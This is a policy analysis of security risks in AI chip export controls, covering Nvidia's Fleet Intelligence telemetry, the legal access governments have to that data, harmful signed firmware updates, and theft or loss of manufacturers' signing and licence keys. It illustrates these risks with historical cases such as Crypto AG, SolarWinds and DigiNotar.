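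Nvidia has commercial reasons to be interested in data on how heavily customers use their chips. It rents out computing through DGX Cloud, in competition with some of the companies that buy its chips. Load data would show which of those companies had spare capacity and which would soon need to order more. Nvidia is also setting up a team under a new vice-president for global intelligence and national security. According to TechRadar, the team will work with intelligence agencies to assess risks from the company's products, services and customers. Nvidia has not said whether the team will be able to use Fleet Intelligence data, but such a team would have an obvious reason to request records of what customers' chips are doing.

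BIS would get the data through audits. Infobae reported that, according to an Nvidia spokesperson, regulators who wanted data would contact the users directly. That may become the normal procedure, but officials have already gone to Nvidia for information in at least one case. In May 2025, the Commerce Department sought Nvidia's sales records while investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China. A month later, it inspected the site with the Singaporean authorities. The Commerce and Justice departments gave this account, which MeriTalk reported in *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. Telemetry would have been at least as useful to the investigators as sales records.

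An audit for smuggling needs little more than a chip's identity and location, but officials now have a reason to want usage data as well. In November 2026 BIS issued a rule on renting out chips remotely, which ties licences partly to how much computing power a data centre will provide and where its customers are headquartered. One threshold is 12 million units on the official performance scale, or roughly 760 H100s. Load records would help officials check a data centre's declarations, although Nvidia has mentioned audits only of identity and location.

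Intelligence agencies can use legal orders that the customer may never hear about. Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government compel American communications and cloud providers to help it collect foreign intelligence on foreigners outside the United States. A special court approves the general procedures but not each target, and a target can be a company. In 2024 Congress extended the duty to help to many other businesses with access to equipment that carries or stores communications. It renewed the power only until April 2026, so new surveillance programmes after that depend on further renewals. Fleet Intelligence looks like a cloud service the law covers, but no public ruling has settled whether a machine's temperature and power readings count as communications.

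The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires American providers to hand over customer data they control, even if they store it abroad, once investigators have a valid warrant, court order or subpoena. A customer therefore could not keep telemetry away from American prosecutors merely by persuading Nvidia to store it in Singapore or Frankfurt. The Act serves criminal investigations, which can include chip smuggling, and does not by itself authorise intelligence gathering.

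Chinese chips could also expose their buyers to state surveillance. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work and to keep what they learn of it secret. Lawyers disagree about how far that duty extends, particularly for companies' activities abroad. But a Chinese vendor such as Huawei would find it hard to refuse a request for telemetry, and a foreign customer would have little chance of learning about the request or challenging it in court. Buyers could reduce the risk by choosing chips, from any country, that report nothing to their maker.

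An intruder could get this data without legal authority. A stolen customer login could expose that customer's fleet, while a break-in at the service itself might expose every enrolled fleet. The number of enrolled fleets grows each time Nvidia requires another group of companies to join. Nvidia's *Cross-Organizational Data Sharing* explains that customers can also let other organisations see their data, for instance so that a cloud provider can help them with faults. An administrator has to set this up, and each new organisation adds accounts that an attacker could steal.

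The customer's own network poses a smaller risk. By default, only the server's administrator can query the agent directly. To connect other monitoring tools, an operator can allow queries over an unencrypted network connection, and a mistake in that setup could let outsiders read the data without accessing Nvidia's cloud.

A foreign intelligence service might prefer to recruit someone who already has access. MeriTalk reported that US officials have disagreed about evidence that China recruited a Megaspeed executive who had a close relationship with Huang. The Justice Department has reached no conclusion, and Huang told senators that he never gave her confidential information. No public report connects the matter to Fleet Intelligence, but the case shows that governments regard personal access to Nvidia as valuable.

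### What remains of the safeguards when enrolment is compulsory

Supporters of tracking can point out that a location check needs only a coarse answer. TRT World reported that security specialists think engineers can build location verification without compromising customers' confidentiality. The timing method is evidence for this view, since it can show that a chip is not in China without locating it to within hundreds of kilometres. This argument is good for location verification alone but weaker for Fleet Intelligence, which combines location with load, power and software versions, and whose zone labels can identify a single data centre.

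Compulsory audits further weaken the privacy that imprecise location tracking provides. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reported that Nvidia plans to visit customers after delivery to make sure that chips remain where they are allowed to be. Nvidia will therefore know the addresses of the sites it inspects, even if its software reports only a rough location. For those sites, the sensitive part of the telemetry is the data on what the chips are doing.

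Nvidia also stresses that the agent is read-only and open-source. Being read-only protects against sabotage, unless a malicious update replaces the program, but not against espionage, which only requires reading. Open code helps more, because a customer can check which readings leave the building, or have the agent write a sample to a local file first. But the published code covers only the program on the customer's server, so nobody outside Nvidia can use it to find out who looks at the data once it arrives. A customer who dislikes what it finds in the code is also less able to object when enrolment is compulsory.

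The customer's control over installation was the strongest of these protections while the service was optional. Customers still have the same technical controls. The manual describes a single command that deletes the server's credentials and stops it sending data, and operators can turn off parts of the agent, or run it offline and save the results to files. But a cloud company in South-East Asia that does not enrol now cannot become an official partner and get preferred access to chips, and a neocloud elsewhere outside the US that does not enrol will break Nvidia's rules. Nvidia has not described the consequences of breaking them. For a company whose whole business is renting out Nvidia's chips, even a small risk to its supply would be a strong reason to leave the agent running.

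Offline collection might let customers withhold load and power data, which an auditor looking for smuggled chips does not need. Nvidia and BIS would have to accept a file prepared for each audit instead of a continuous stream. Nvidia has not said whether it would accept this.

A neocloud can consent to the Fleet Intelligence agent only on its own behalf, but much of the telemetry comes from the training runs of companies that rent its chips. A tenant in Jakarta or Paris may not know the agent is there or have agreed to it. The tenant could look for a provider that does not use Fleet Intelligence, but Nvidia now requires every neocloud outside the United States to use it.

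## Hidden access and sabotage through signed software updates

The agent that collects Fleet Intelligence data is read-only, and any customer can inspect its code. Neither protection applies to the firmware inside the chip. Nvidia doesn't publish most of that code, and a chip runs any version that carries the right signature. Whoever signs firmware can therefore change what a chip reports, how it handles its owner's data and when it stops working. There is no public evidence that a maker of AI chips has signed a malicious update. The precedents come from other equipment, and nearly all involve spying.

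### Why signing is a greater power than licensing

An authoriser that issues operating licences can approve a request, refuse it or vary the allowance, but the chip's own software and circuits determine how the chip responds. Whoever signs the firmware controls that software, and could release a version that treats a valid licence as expired or counts down the allowance twice as fast.

Petrie's 2025 design limits what signed updates can do by building the licence check into circuits that no update can change. But the small controller that collects the nonces and hands out the licences could still run ordinary firmware. The security blocks would treat this controller as untrusted, so bad firmware on it could not forge a licence, but it could fail to deliver a real one, which would stop the chip. Other firmware would still manage the chip's memory, power and clock speed.

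A signer can also target one customer. Each chip has an identity number, and firmware can behave differently on chips whose numbers are on a list. A researcher who tested a chip of the same model that wasn't on the list would find nothing wrong.

Attestation can expose software inserted by someone other than the signer, but it offers little protection against the signer itself. If Nvidia signed a harmful release and added it to the values its own checking service expects, the chip would still pass the check.

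A legitimate signer might do harm by choice or because a state compels it. It might also do harm unknowingly, if an intruder has broken into its build system, the computers that turn source code into finished software. The signature is genuine in each case. (A thief with a stolen signing key could do the same damage without the signer.)

### What a harmful update could do

A harmful update can copy data out. A chip has to work on training data and model weights in usable form, so its firmware is well placed to reach them. Sending them out of the building is harder, because a chip normally reaches the internet only through its server. A model with 400 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 800 gigabytes, and a company that monitors its outgoing traffic has a fair chance of noticing a transfer that large. It would be much less likely to notice the transfer of an encryption key of a few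 dozen bytes.

An update that disables chips doesn't need to send data out, but the owner notices at once. Such damage can spread widely. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the file within 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand. Recovery might be harder still for owners of AI chips. Rollback protection, which stops smugglers from reinstalling old firmware, could also stop a lawful owner from returning to the last version that worked.

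An update could also leave the chips running but make some of their results slightly wrong. Fixed circuits perform the multiplications, but firmware controls the conditions those circuits need to work correctly. The vendor's drivers and mathematical libraries, which customers also update, affect the arithmetic more directly.

This kind of sabotage is the hardest to notice, especially in AI training. A bank can check that its accounts balance, but engineers can't check a model's weights this way, because training adjusts billions of them over many small steps and nobody can say in advance what any one weight should be. If the finished model is disappointing, its developers will probably suspect the data or the settings before the chips. Repeating a 60-day run on 16,000 H100s to find out would cost about another $46 million, assuming two dollars per chip-hour.

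Even healthy chips give slightly different answers to the same calculation, because they round. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 plus 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds up to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but a large cluster may add its numbers in a different order each time, so engineers learn to accept small discrepancies.

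Undetected errors, which engineers call silent data corruption, also happen without a saboteur. Meta's 2024 paper on its Llama 3 models reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,000 H100s, and attributed six to this cause. Google expected such faults to affect training every week or two, according to its 2023 report on its first Gemini models. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) compared training on faulty machines with training on healthy ones. Most of the individual errors were small, but the models ended up with different weights, and in some cases the training error suddenly jumped.

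Engineers can often find a faulty chip by running the same calculation on another chip and comparing the answers. This works because random faults rarely affect two chips in the same way. A signed update could put the same fault into every chip, so the answers would match. A chip from another manufacturer would provide a better check, but it may round numbers differently, so engineers allow for small differences, and an error within that margin could go unnoticed.

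Sabotaging AI training is also difficult. Training tolerates a lot of random noise, so a very small error may do no harm, while a large one shows up in the measurements engineers watch every day. No one is publicly known to have degraded a large AI model through its chips. The closest precedent is Stuxnet, a computer worm that researchers discovered in 2010. It changed the speed of centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant while the operators saw normal readings, and they reportedly blamed faulty parts.

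### Crypto AG and the vendor that chose to deceive

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to governments. According to *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by the Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight committee, the Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation, American intelligence used the company with its Swedish owner's consent, then took it over jointly with West German intelligence in 1970. The company exported "weak" machines, whose encryption the agencies could break with realistic effort.

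Nehring (2020) reported in *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?* that more than 120 countries bought Crypto AG's equipment, but the Soviet Union and China never did. The Washington Post's investigation, reprinted in the Daily Herald, named Iran, India, Pakistan and the Vatican among the customers. In the 1980s, roughly 40 per cent of the foreign communications that US codebreakers processed came from these machines, according to a classified CIA history cited by Daily Sabah (2020). German intelligence left the partnership in 1993, and the CIA dissolved the company in 2018.

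The Swiss committee had no doubt that the CIA history was authentic, though it found errors in the details about Switzerland. Confirmation came more than 40 years after the company's former head of research told the Swiss federal police, in 1977, who owned it and what it was doing to its export models. The army's signals office did not obtain a suitable machine until 1982. A year later it reported that it could neither prove nor rule out tampering, although the circuits did not match the user manual. In 1994 the police questioned 21 people connected with the company, and only two could describe any alleged manipulation. Swiss foreign intelligence had been getting reliable information about the scheme since autumn 1993, but kept it from the country's political leaders.

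Buyers of AI chips, like Crypto AG's customers, depend on equipment they cannot fully examine. The Crypto AG case shows that even specialists with the machine in front of them may be unable to tell whether someone has tampered with it. The main difference is that Crypto AG concealed its owners, whereas every buyer knows that Nvidia is an American company subject to American law. Crypto AG also had to build in the weakness before the sale, but a chip vendor could add one in a later update to selected customers and remove it in the next, leaving investigators very little to find.

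The Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation believes that Switzerland's own authorities never received weak encryption machines. One reason it gives is that they could test the equipment and even influence its design. It concluded that authorities can do this only with suppliers who develop and manufacture in Switzerland, and that the government should not buy encryption from abroad. Hardly any country could follow this advice for AI chips, because so few can make advanced ones.

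### The order for Apple to sign special software

In February 2016 the FBI wanted to search an iPhone used by one of the San Bernardino shooters. The phone would erase its data after ten wrong passcodes. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Order Compelling Apple, Inc. to Assist Agents in Search* (2016) required Apple to disable the erasure, let the FBI enter passcodes electronically and remove the software's delays between attempts. Apple could comply by supplying a signed software file that would run only on that phone.

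An iPhone rejects system software that Apple has not signed, so the FBI could not have used a file it wrote itself. Department of Justice lawyers told the court that Apple had the "exclusive technical means" to help.

Apple refused, and its *A Message to Our Customers* (2016) called the software a backdoor and compared it to a master key for hundreds of millions of locks. That comparison overstates what the software could have done, because the order required Apple to code the phone's unique identifier into it, and changing the identifier to unlock another phone would have invalidated the signature. Apple's stronger argument was that it could not guarantee the government would stop at one phone. Once Apple had written the software, it could have produced a version for another phone with little extra work, and it would have found the next order harder to resist.

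The case showed that a US magistrate was willing to issue such an order, but the courts never settled whether it was lawful. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Search of an Apple iPhone* records that the government told the court on 28 March that it had got into the phone without Apple's help. The judge cancelled the order the next day.

This is the closest precedent for compelled signing of chip firmware. A government could make almost the same technical request of a chip vendor, asking for an update that runs only on chips with certain identity numbers. But the circumstances would be less favourable to the owner. The FBI already had the iPhone, a search warrant and the consent of the phone's legal owner, and Apple could fight the order in public. The owner of a foreign data centre might never learn that an order existed, and the vendor might be barred from disclosing it.

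### SolarWinds and the intruder in the build system

SolarWinds, an American company, makes a program called Orion that large organisations use to manage their networks. Intruders got into the company's build system and installed software that detected when a new version of Orion was being built. The software replaced one source code file with a doctored copy, then restored the original after the build. SolarWinds signed the altered version because its staff believed it was their own work.

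SolarWinds distributed the altered updates between March and June 2020, and by its own estimate fewer than 18,000 customers installed them. The intruders exploited only some of these customers, which the White House later counted as nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. The hidden code could stay inactive for up to two weeks before contacting its controllers, so a customer who tested the update on a spare machine for a few days might have seen nothing unusual. The security company FireEye discovered the operation in December 2020 while investigating a break-in at its own offices. In April 2021 the US government formally blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service.

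SolarWinds' customers followed the usual security advice by installing signed updates from the real vendor. Owners of AI chips would do the same, so an intruder in a chip vendor's build system could exploit their trust too. SolarWinds' Orion software ran on ordinary servers with wide access to customers' networks, and chip firmware has much less access. But outside experts could take Orion apart with standard tools once they suspected it. Far fewer people know how to examine chip firmware, so a similar operation there might last longer. Public logs of updates could make it harder to send a special version to a few customers, but they would not have revealed a change that SolarWinds sent to everyone.

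### Lawful-access systems in the wrong hands

Telephone exchanges usually contain a function that copies calls to the police when a court orders a wiretap. *The Athens Affair*, a 2007 article by Prevelakis and Spinellis, explains how unknown intruders used this function to eavesdrop on the Greek government. Vodafone Greece had received the function in an upgrade from the Swedish manufacturer Ericsson in early 2003, but had not bought the separate program that manages and records wiretaps. The intruders installed their own software in three exchanges in August 2004, just before the Athens Olympics, and in a fourth in October.

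The software changed 29 of the roughly 1,760 blocks of code in an exchange and activated the wiretap function directly. It copied calls from about 100 phones to 14 mobile phones that the intruders had registered. The targets included the prime minister, the defence and foreign ministers, and an employee of the US embassy. Without the management program, Vodafone's staff had no list of active wiretaps to compare with those that a court had authorised.

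In January 2005 the intruders updated their software and accidentally disrupted text messages, which led Ericsson to investigate. Vodafone removed the software in March, before the police could trace the receiving phones, and later lost access logs and destroyed visitor books that might have identified a suspect. A Greek regulator fined the company €76 million. Investigators established how the wiretaps worked but not who was responsible. In 2015 Greek authorities issued an arrest warrant for a former official at the US embassy, but no court is known to have convicted anyone.

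A chip control system could create a similar opening. If a manufacturer built licence checks into every chip, an intruder might find a way to activate them in chips whose owners did not need a licence. Those owners might have no reason to monitor a function they never used. A chip with a root of trust does have a defence that the exchanges apparently lacked, because it rejects unsigned code automatically. Intruders would need to involve the signer, steal a key or find a flaw in the check. Vodafone's technicians relied on checksums, a kind of fingerprint, to verify the software, and Prevelakis and Spinellis suspect that the intruders had altered the command that displayed them.

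Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American telephone companies, is a more recent case, but the evidence about wiretap systems is less clear. In November 2024 the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, confirmed that hackers affiliated with China had stolen call records from several companies and copied information that was "subject to U.S. law enforcement requests pursuant to court orders". This does not establish that the hackers entered the interception systems. Nextgov's *FBI asks public for tips about Salt Typhoon telecom hacks* (2025) reports that they reached at least nine companies and their systems for handling legal requests. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, however, a Congressional Research Service report concludes only that the hackers "may have" infiltrated such a system.

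The official account alone shows why records of surveillance are worth stealing. China could use a list of wiretap orders to learn which of its agents the FBI was watching. An authoriser's records would be similarly valuable because they would show who had applied for licences, for how many chips and perhaps for what purpose. The authoriser would have a much smaller system to defend than a national telephone company, but it would have to defend it for years. In August 2025, CISA (2025) and its partners warned that Chinese state hackers, whose activity overlapped with Salt Typhoon, were working to keep long-term access to networks around the world.

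### What licensing adds to a chip that already accepts updates

Supporters of operating licences can reply that AI chips already accept signed firmware, so a vendor that wanted to spy on its customers or shut down their chips could do so today. This is largely correct about the vendor's technical power. Licences would have more effect on how easily a government could use that power, how often owners would be exposed to it, and how many people could stop a chip.

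A licensing law would give the vendor or the authoriser an ongoing legal duty. In 2016 the US government had to rely on the All Writs Act, a general law from 1789, and Apple could object that the software did not exist and was too dangerous to create. If a law already required every chip to check for a licence, a vendor could not make that objection to an order to refuse one. The dispute would be about whether the government could use the function in a particular case, which is a narrower question and probably easier for the government to win.

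NVIDIA distinguishes a hardwired kill switch from software tools, including timely patches, that customers use with their "knowledge and consent". Few owners know exactly what a patch contains, but the need for their consent gives them some protection because they can delay the patch, try it on a few machines or refuse it. These precautions would catch an update that broke chips immediately, but not one that waited before acting, as the SolarWinds code did. Licensing would also require regular contact with an authoriser. Under daily licences, a chip would need approval 365 times a year, and the authoriser could withhold approval from chips without the latest firmware. Most of the added danger comes from that condition rather than the licence message itself, though the condition would also get security fixes to owners who neglect them.

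Today, an attacker who wanted to stop a customer's chips through an update would have to write harmful firmware and get it signed, and the file might later serve as evidence. If chips needed operating licences to run, the authoriser could stop them by not replying to licence requests. An insider or intruder at the authoriser could do the same without access to the vendor's signing key.

A licence only allows a chip to run, so it cannot by itself copy data or corrupt results. But if renewal required the latest firmware, licensing would help a hostile signer do both, because owners could not refuse an update and keep their chips running. With or without licensing, a state that wanted to do either would need the help of whoever signs the firmware. A country that bought American chips and refused operating licences would avoid a new way of being cut off and a new pressure to install updates,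 but it would still have to trust the signer not to spy on its data centres or corrupt their results.

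## Theft or loss of the manufacturer's root key

The SolarWinds intruders had to trick SolarWinds into signing their code, but a thief who copies a signing key can sign files on a laptop in another country, and every chip that trusts the key will accept them as genuine. Destroying every copy of a key can do as much harm as stealing one, because nobody can then sign anything the chips will accept.

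### The keys below the root

A manufacturer uses its root key mainly to sign certificates, short statements that identify another public key and its permitted uses. A chip that receives new firmware therefore checks that the root key certified the firmware key, and then that the firmware key signed the file. This lets the manufacturer keep the root key offline and bring it out a few times a year, while staff use the firmware key for each release. If someone steals the firmware key, the manufacturer can certify a new one and tell chips to reject the old one. Nvidia's product documentation for the H100, which Petrie quotes, lists this kind of key revocation as a feature.

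A full control system would need at least three keys below the root, one each to sign firmware, issue licences and certify chips' identities. Each chip also has its own private key for attestation.

| Stolen key | What the thief could do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Root key | Certify replacements for every key below it, and so do everything in the next three rows | Cannot forge licences if the chip has a separate licence key wired into its circuits |
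| Firmware key | Run any firmware, including versions that ignore licences or refuse to work | Must get the file onto the chip |
| Licence key | Unlock any chip that accepts this key's licences | Cannot order a running chip to stop |
| Identity-certifying key | Invent chips that pass attestation, and fake their identity and location reports | Cannot change what real chips do |
| One chip's own key | Impersonate that chip | Affects one chip |

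Whether a thief could use the manufacturer's keys to issue licences depends on the chip's design. In the 2024 firmware design, a thief with the firmware key could replace the regulator's public key with their own and start issuing licences. Petrie therefore wants the manufacturer's key guarded as closely as the regulator's, and notes that an attacker could get the same result by persuading an employee to introduce a backdoor. The 2025 design hardwires the public key for licences, so a thief could not forge a licence with either the root key or the firmware key.

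Theft of the identity-certifying key would mostly affect tracking. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe a recent US indictment of three men connected with the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the men replaced servers already smuggled to China with non-working replicas, and fooled inspectors by putting the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers on them. Attestation would expose such a replica because it has no certified key to sign with. A smuggler who had the identity-certifying key could put a cheap processor in the replica, certify it as an H100 and have it answer location checks from the declared address. Inspectors would then have to test whether the machine could do an H100's work.

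Smugglers could also attack chips one at a time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls protection of each chip's private key the main security issue for on-chip location checks. Researchers have extracted attestation keys from commercial chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) cites Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's root-of-trust and protected-computing technologies. It expects on-chip checks to have design flaws that would take a major effort to repair, perhaps including replacing millions of chips.

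### A stolen licence key turns chips on

In a deadman's-switch design, a chip stops unless it keeps receiving licences. Someone who steals the licence key can make these licences and so keep any chip running, but cannot use the key to stop a chip, because the design has no stop message.

An attacker who wanted to stop chips would have to destroy the licence key, block the delivery of licences or obtain the firmware key. Petrie analyses the first two, along with theft. Destroying every copy of the licence key would permanently disable the chips. If the attacker only blocked delivery, the chips would stop when their allowances ran out and could restart once somebody restored it.

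Petrie suggests keeping several encrypted backups of the root key in different places to protect against deletion. To protect against theft, he suggests using hardened storage, requiring several parties to sign together, and using different keys for different batches of chips. Backups make theft harder to prevent because each one is another copy that could be stolen.

In the worst case, an attacker would copy the licence key, destroy the authoriser's copies, and become the only person able to issue licences. Lawful owners would then have to buy licences from the attacker or lose the use of their chips. Criminals already do something similar with ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and leaves the attacker with the only key.

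The 2024 firmware design may also allow a thief to stop chips with the licence key alone. Its chips accept only licences numbered higher than the last one they used. A thief could sign a licence that has the highest possible number and allows only one clock cycle of use. A chip that accepted it would stop almost immediately and then reject every genuine licence until the manufacturer supplied new firmware. The thief would still have to load the licence onto each chip, for instance by breaking into the owner's servers or the service that distributes licences. A limit on how far the number can jump would prevent this attack.

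### A theft from a fleet of one million chips

Suppose an authoriser controls the licences for one million chips of the 2025 design, each about as fast as an H100. Smugglers have taken 20,000 of the chips, and the authoriser has refused to license those. An intruder then breaks into one of the machines that sign licences, copies the key and sells forged licences to the smugglers.

Until the theft is discovered, lawful owners notice nothing, because the authoriser still has its key and their 980,000 chips still get licences on time. Each smuggled chip has 1,000 blocks that need renewal twice a day, so together the smuggled chips need 40 million forged signatures daily, or about 460 a second, which one ordinary server can produce. The authoriser's records don't show these signatures because its machines did not make them. If this goes on for 180 days and the smuggled chips achieve 40 per cent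 of their maximum speed, they perform about 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, roughly three times the computation Meta used to train its largest Llama 3.1 model.

The authoriser would probably learn of the theft from outside the licensing system, because a forged licence is identical to a genuine one and no chip can report it. An informer might come forward, or police might raid a warehouse and find chips still running months after they should have stopped. The authoriser would then know that someone had the key, but perhaps not when they took it or how many other people had bought forged licences.

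Whether the authoriser can revoke the stolen key depends on the chip. If the public key is hardwired, the authoriser cannot make the chips reject the old key or accept a new one. If the authoriser stops signing licences, the 980,000 lawful chips shut down within days, while the 20,000 smuggled ones keep running on forged licences. It therefore has to keep using a key it knows has been stolen. Lawful owners still need licences, but the system no longer stops anyone who can buy a forged one.

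Replacing the million chips would cost $25 billion at an assumed price of $25,000 each. A government would more likely wait until newer chips with a different key made the old ones less important. Petrie cites an estimate that the stock of computing power from Nvidia chips doubles every ten months. If the million chips supplied all of that computing power at first, they would supply an eighth of it after two and a half years.

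Revocation works better in the 2024 firmware design. The manufacturer releases firmware that contains a new licence key and raises the rollback counter so that updated chips cannot return to the old version. The authoriser has to sign with both keys while owners install the update. If 99 per cent of the lawful chips have it after a month and the authoriser then retires the old key, the other 9,800 will stop once their stored licences run out. The 20,000 smuggled chips will keep running because the smugglers don't install the update. Petrie warns that owners who never move past a vulnerable release can exploit it indefinitely. The same is true of a stolen licence key. However, licences forged with the old key will not work on updated chips that are stolen later.

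Theft of the firmware key could be much more destructive if the thief could deliver files to the chips. The thief might break into the manufacturer's download server and distribute an update that disables the chips. The update could also raise the rollback counter to its maximum, so that the chips reject every repair the manufacturer sends. To prevent this, the manufacturer would have to revoke the stolen key before the thief's file reached the chips. Even that might fail if the thief had the root key, because the thief could certify another firmware key each time the manufacturer revoked one.

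### Hardwired and replaceable keys

Petrie chose to hardwire the public key to reduce the risk that someone misconfigures it after manufacture, by accident or on purpose. But a hardwired key can't be replaced, so theft of the matching private key would permanently defeat the control, and deletion of every copy would permanently disable the chips. If licences last a few days, the whole fleet would be idle within a week of the deletion. Even without an attacker, a fire, a botched equipment upgrade or a disorderly bankruptcy could destroy the last copies.

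A replaceable key makes recovery possible, but whoever is authorised to replace it can also take control of licensing. The manufacturer could install its own licence key and shut out the regulator, or a court could order it to install one that belongs to another government. A thief who stole the key that authorises replacements could also install a licence key of their own. Adding another key above that one doesn't solve the problem, because the chip still needs some key or rule, fixed at manufacture, that determines which replacements it accepts.

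Chip designers can reduce the danger by providing for spare root keys. NXP's i.MX processors, common in cars and industrial machines, can recognise up to four root keys, and the manufacturer can permanently retire three of them by burning fuses in the chip. This helps only if the manufacturer stores the spares separately from the key in use. For licences, a chip could accept either of two hardwired keys. The manufacturer could then lose one and still issue licences, but a thief could forge them by stealing either key.

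Replacing a root key can be slow even when nobody has stolen it. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's system of names and addresses, planned to change the root key that protects domain names in October 2017. It postponed the change after finding that some network operators' systems were not ready, and completed it a year later with little disruption. An authoriser replacing a stolen key would want to finish sooner.

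### Keys that customers could not change

RSA, an American security company, sold SecurID tokens, which are small fobs that display a new login code at short intervals. Each token computes its codes from a secret number called a seed, and anyone with the seed can compute the same codes. An account reposted by HITB says RSA kept the seeds on a single, well-protected server called the "seed warehouse". In March 2011 intruders got in, and RSA's security staff were already hunting them when they realised the seeds were the target.

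RSA found the breach quickly and announced it that month, but the security expert Bruce Schneier pointed out in *RSA Security, Inc Hacked* that the tokens had no upgrade path, so RSA would have to replace them if the attack had compromised them. On 2 June, about 11 weeks after the announcement, RSA confirmed that attackers had used the stolen information against the defence company Lockheed Martin, according to ITPro's *RSA offers token replacement after Lockheed attacks* (2011). RSA had already worked with defence companies and government agencies to replace their tokens early, and it then offered replacements more widely, as Channel Insider's *RSA to Reissue SecurID Tokens* reported. RSA's parent company, EMC, put the cost of recovery at $66 million, and an AI chip costs far more to replace than a plastic fob.

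The keys behind Intel Boot Guard, which checks a computer's firmware at startup, are a closer parallel to a root key in silicon. The computer maker burns a fingerprint of its public key into the hardware, and the machine accepts only firmware signed with the matching private key. In April 2023 a ransomware gang attacked the Taiwanese manufacturer MSI and released 1.5 terabytes of the company's files. *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management* (Matrosov and Pagani, 2025) reports that the files included four private Boot Guard keys, which affected 116 MSI devices, and 27 keys for signing firmware images.

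The theft soon became public because the gang published what it had taken. But MSI could not easily change the fingerprints in machines it had already sold. Two years later, Matrosov and Pagani scanned their collection of firmware and still found leaked Boot Guard keys in files released in 2025.

Private Boot Guard keys have leaked from sources other than MSI. In October 2022 someone posted Lenovo-related firmware files on the code-sharing site GitHub, including five private keys that affected 47 products from Lenovo, Supermicro and Intel. In 2025 Matrosov and Pagani learned that a firmware update package for computers made by Clevo contained two more. These keys could be obtained without theft because they were in files meant for customers. Matrosov and Pagani also found 15 firmware images for another brand, Gigabyte, that used the same keys.

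### Keys that vendors could replace

PKfail, which the firmware security company Binarly disclosed in July 2024, was a similar leak but easier to repair. The leaked key was a Platform Key, the master key of Secure Boot, which checks what a computer loads before its operating system. Whoever holds this key can rewrite the lists of permitted and forbidden signatures. American Megatrends, which supplies firmware to computer makers, had created it as a test key and marked it "DO NOT TRUST". Computer makers were supposed to replace it with their own, but many shipped it unchanged.

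A manufacturer's employee apparently posted the private key on GitHub in January 2023, in an encrypted file with a four-character password. The file stayed online for months, and Binarly disclosed the leak about a year and a half after the file first appeared. Binarly found untrusted Platform Keys in almost 900 devices, in firmware dating back to 2012. Computer makers could issue updates with a new key, and CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates responses to security flaws, pointed users to a tool from Microsoft and its partners for replacing the old one. By May 2025 Matrosov and Pagani had found no affected devices among those released that year.

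Recovery was even quicker when Microsoft lost a key in a system it ran itself. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), an official US inquiry, attributed the intrusion to Storm-0558, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government. The group used a Microsoft signing key from 2016 to forge tokens, the digital passes that show a mail server a user has logged in. It read mail at 22 organisations and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. One victim was the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, whose department administers the chip export controls.

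The intruders had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks. The State Department noticed the intrusion on 15 June 2023 in a detailed log available only with a premium licence, and alerted Microsoft the next day. Microsoft invalidated the key on 24 June, which stopped the forged credentials from working because Microsoft's own servers checked them. To invalidate a stolen key, a chip manufacturer would have to reach machines in other companies' buildings, and some of the machines' owners would not want it to succeed.

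Microsoft pursued 46 hypotheses about the theft, but nine months later it still did not know how or when the group had obtained the key. It suspects a link to a 2021 break-in by the same group, in which case the theft went unnoticed for about two years. In September 2023, Microsoft said the key had most probably come from a crash dump, a file that a computer saves when it fails. It had no evidence that such a file contained the key, and did not publicly correct the statement until March 2024.

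Two of Microsoft's mistakes are relevant to chip keys. The stolen key was supposed to work only for consumer accounts, but the mail system also accepted it for business accounts because its developers had assumed a software library made the necessary checks (Microsoft, 2023). Separate firmware, licence and identity keys give little protection if a chip accepts one in place of another. Microsoft had also meant to retire the key in March 2021, but it stopped replacing consumer keys that year after the manual process caused a major outage. An authoriser would also be tempted to stop replacing keys if each replacement risked stopping lawful chips.

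### Thieves who did not need the root key

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority, a company that vouches for the identity of websites by signing their public keys. In 2011 an intruder gained remote control of its servers and used them to sign certificates in the names of Google, Skype and others. According to Threatpost's *Final Report on DigiNotar Hack Shows Total Compromise of CA Servers*, investigators identified 531 rogue certificates and considered the list incomplete. The intruder did not need to copy DigiNotar's keys, because anyone who controlled the servers could sign with them. Machines that sign operating licences around the clock would be vulnerable to the same method.

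The earliest traces of the attack date from 17 June 2011, and it went undetected for more than a month, according to IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands*. DigiNotar then revoked the rogue certificates it had found, but it missed one for Google. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, criticised the company in *Operation Black Tulip* for not immediately telling its customers or the authorities. The public learned of the breach in late August, after an Iranian user reported a browser warning. By then someone had used the Google certificate to intercept traffic from 298,140 internet addresses, according to iTnews' *DigiNotar hack details revealed by Dutch Govt*.

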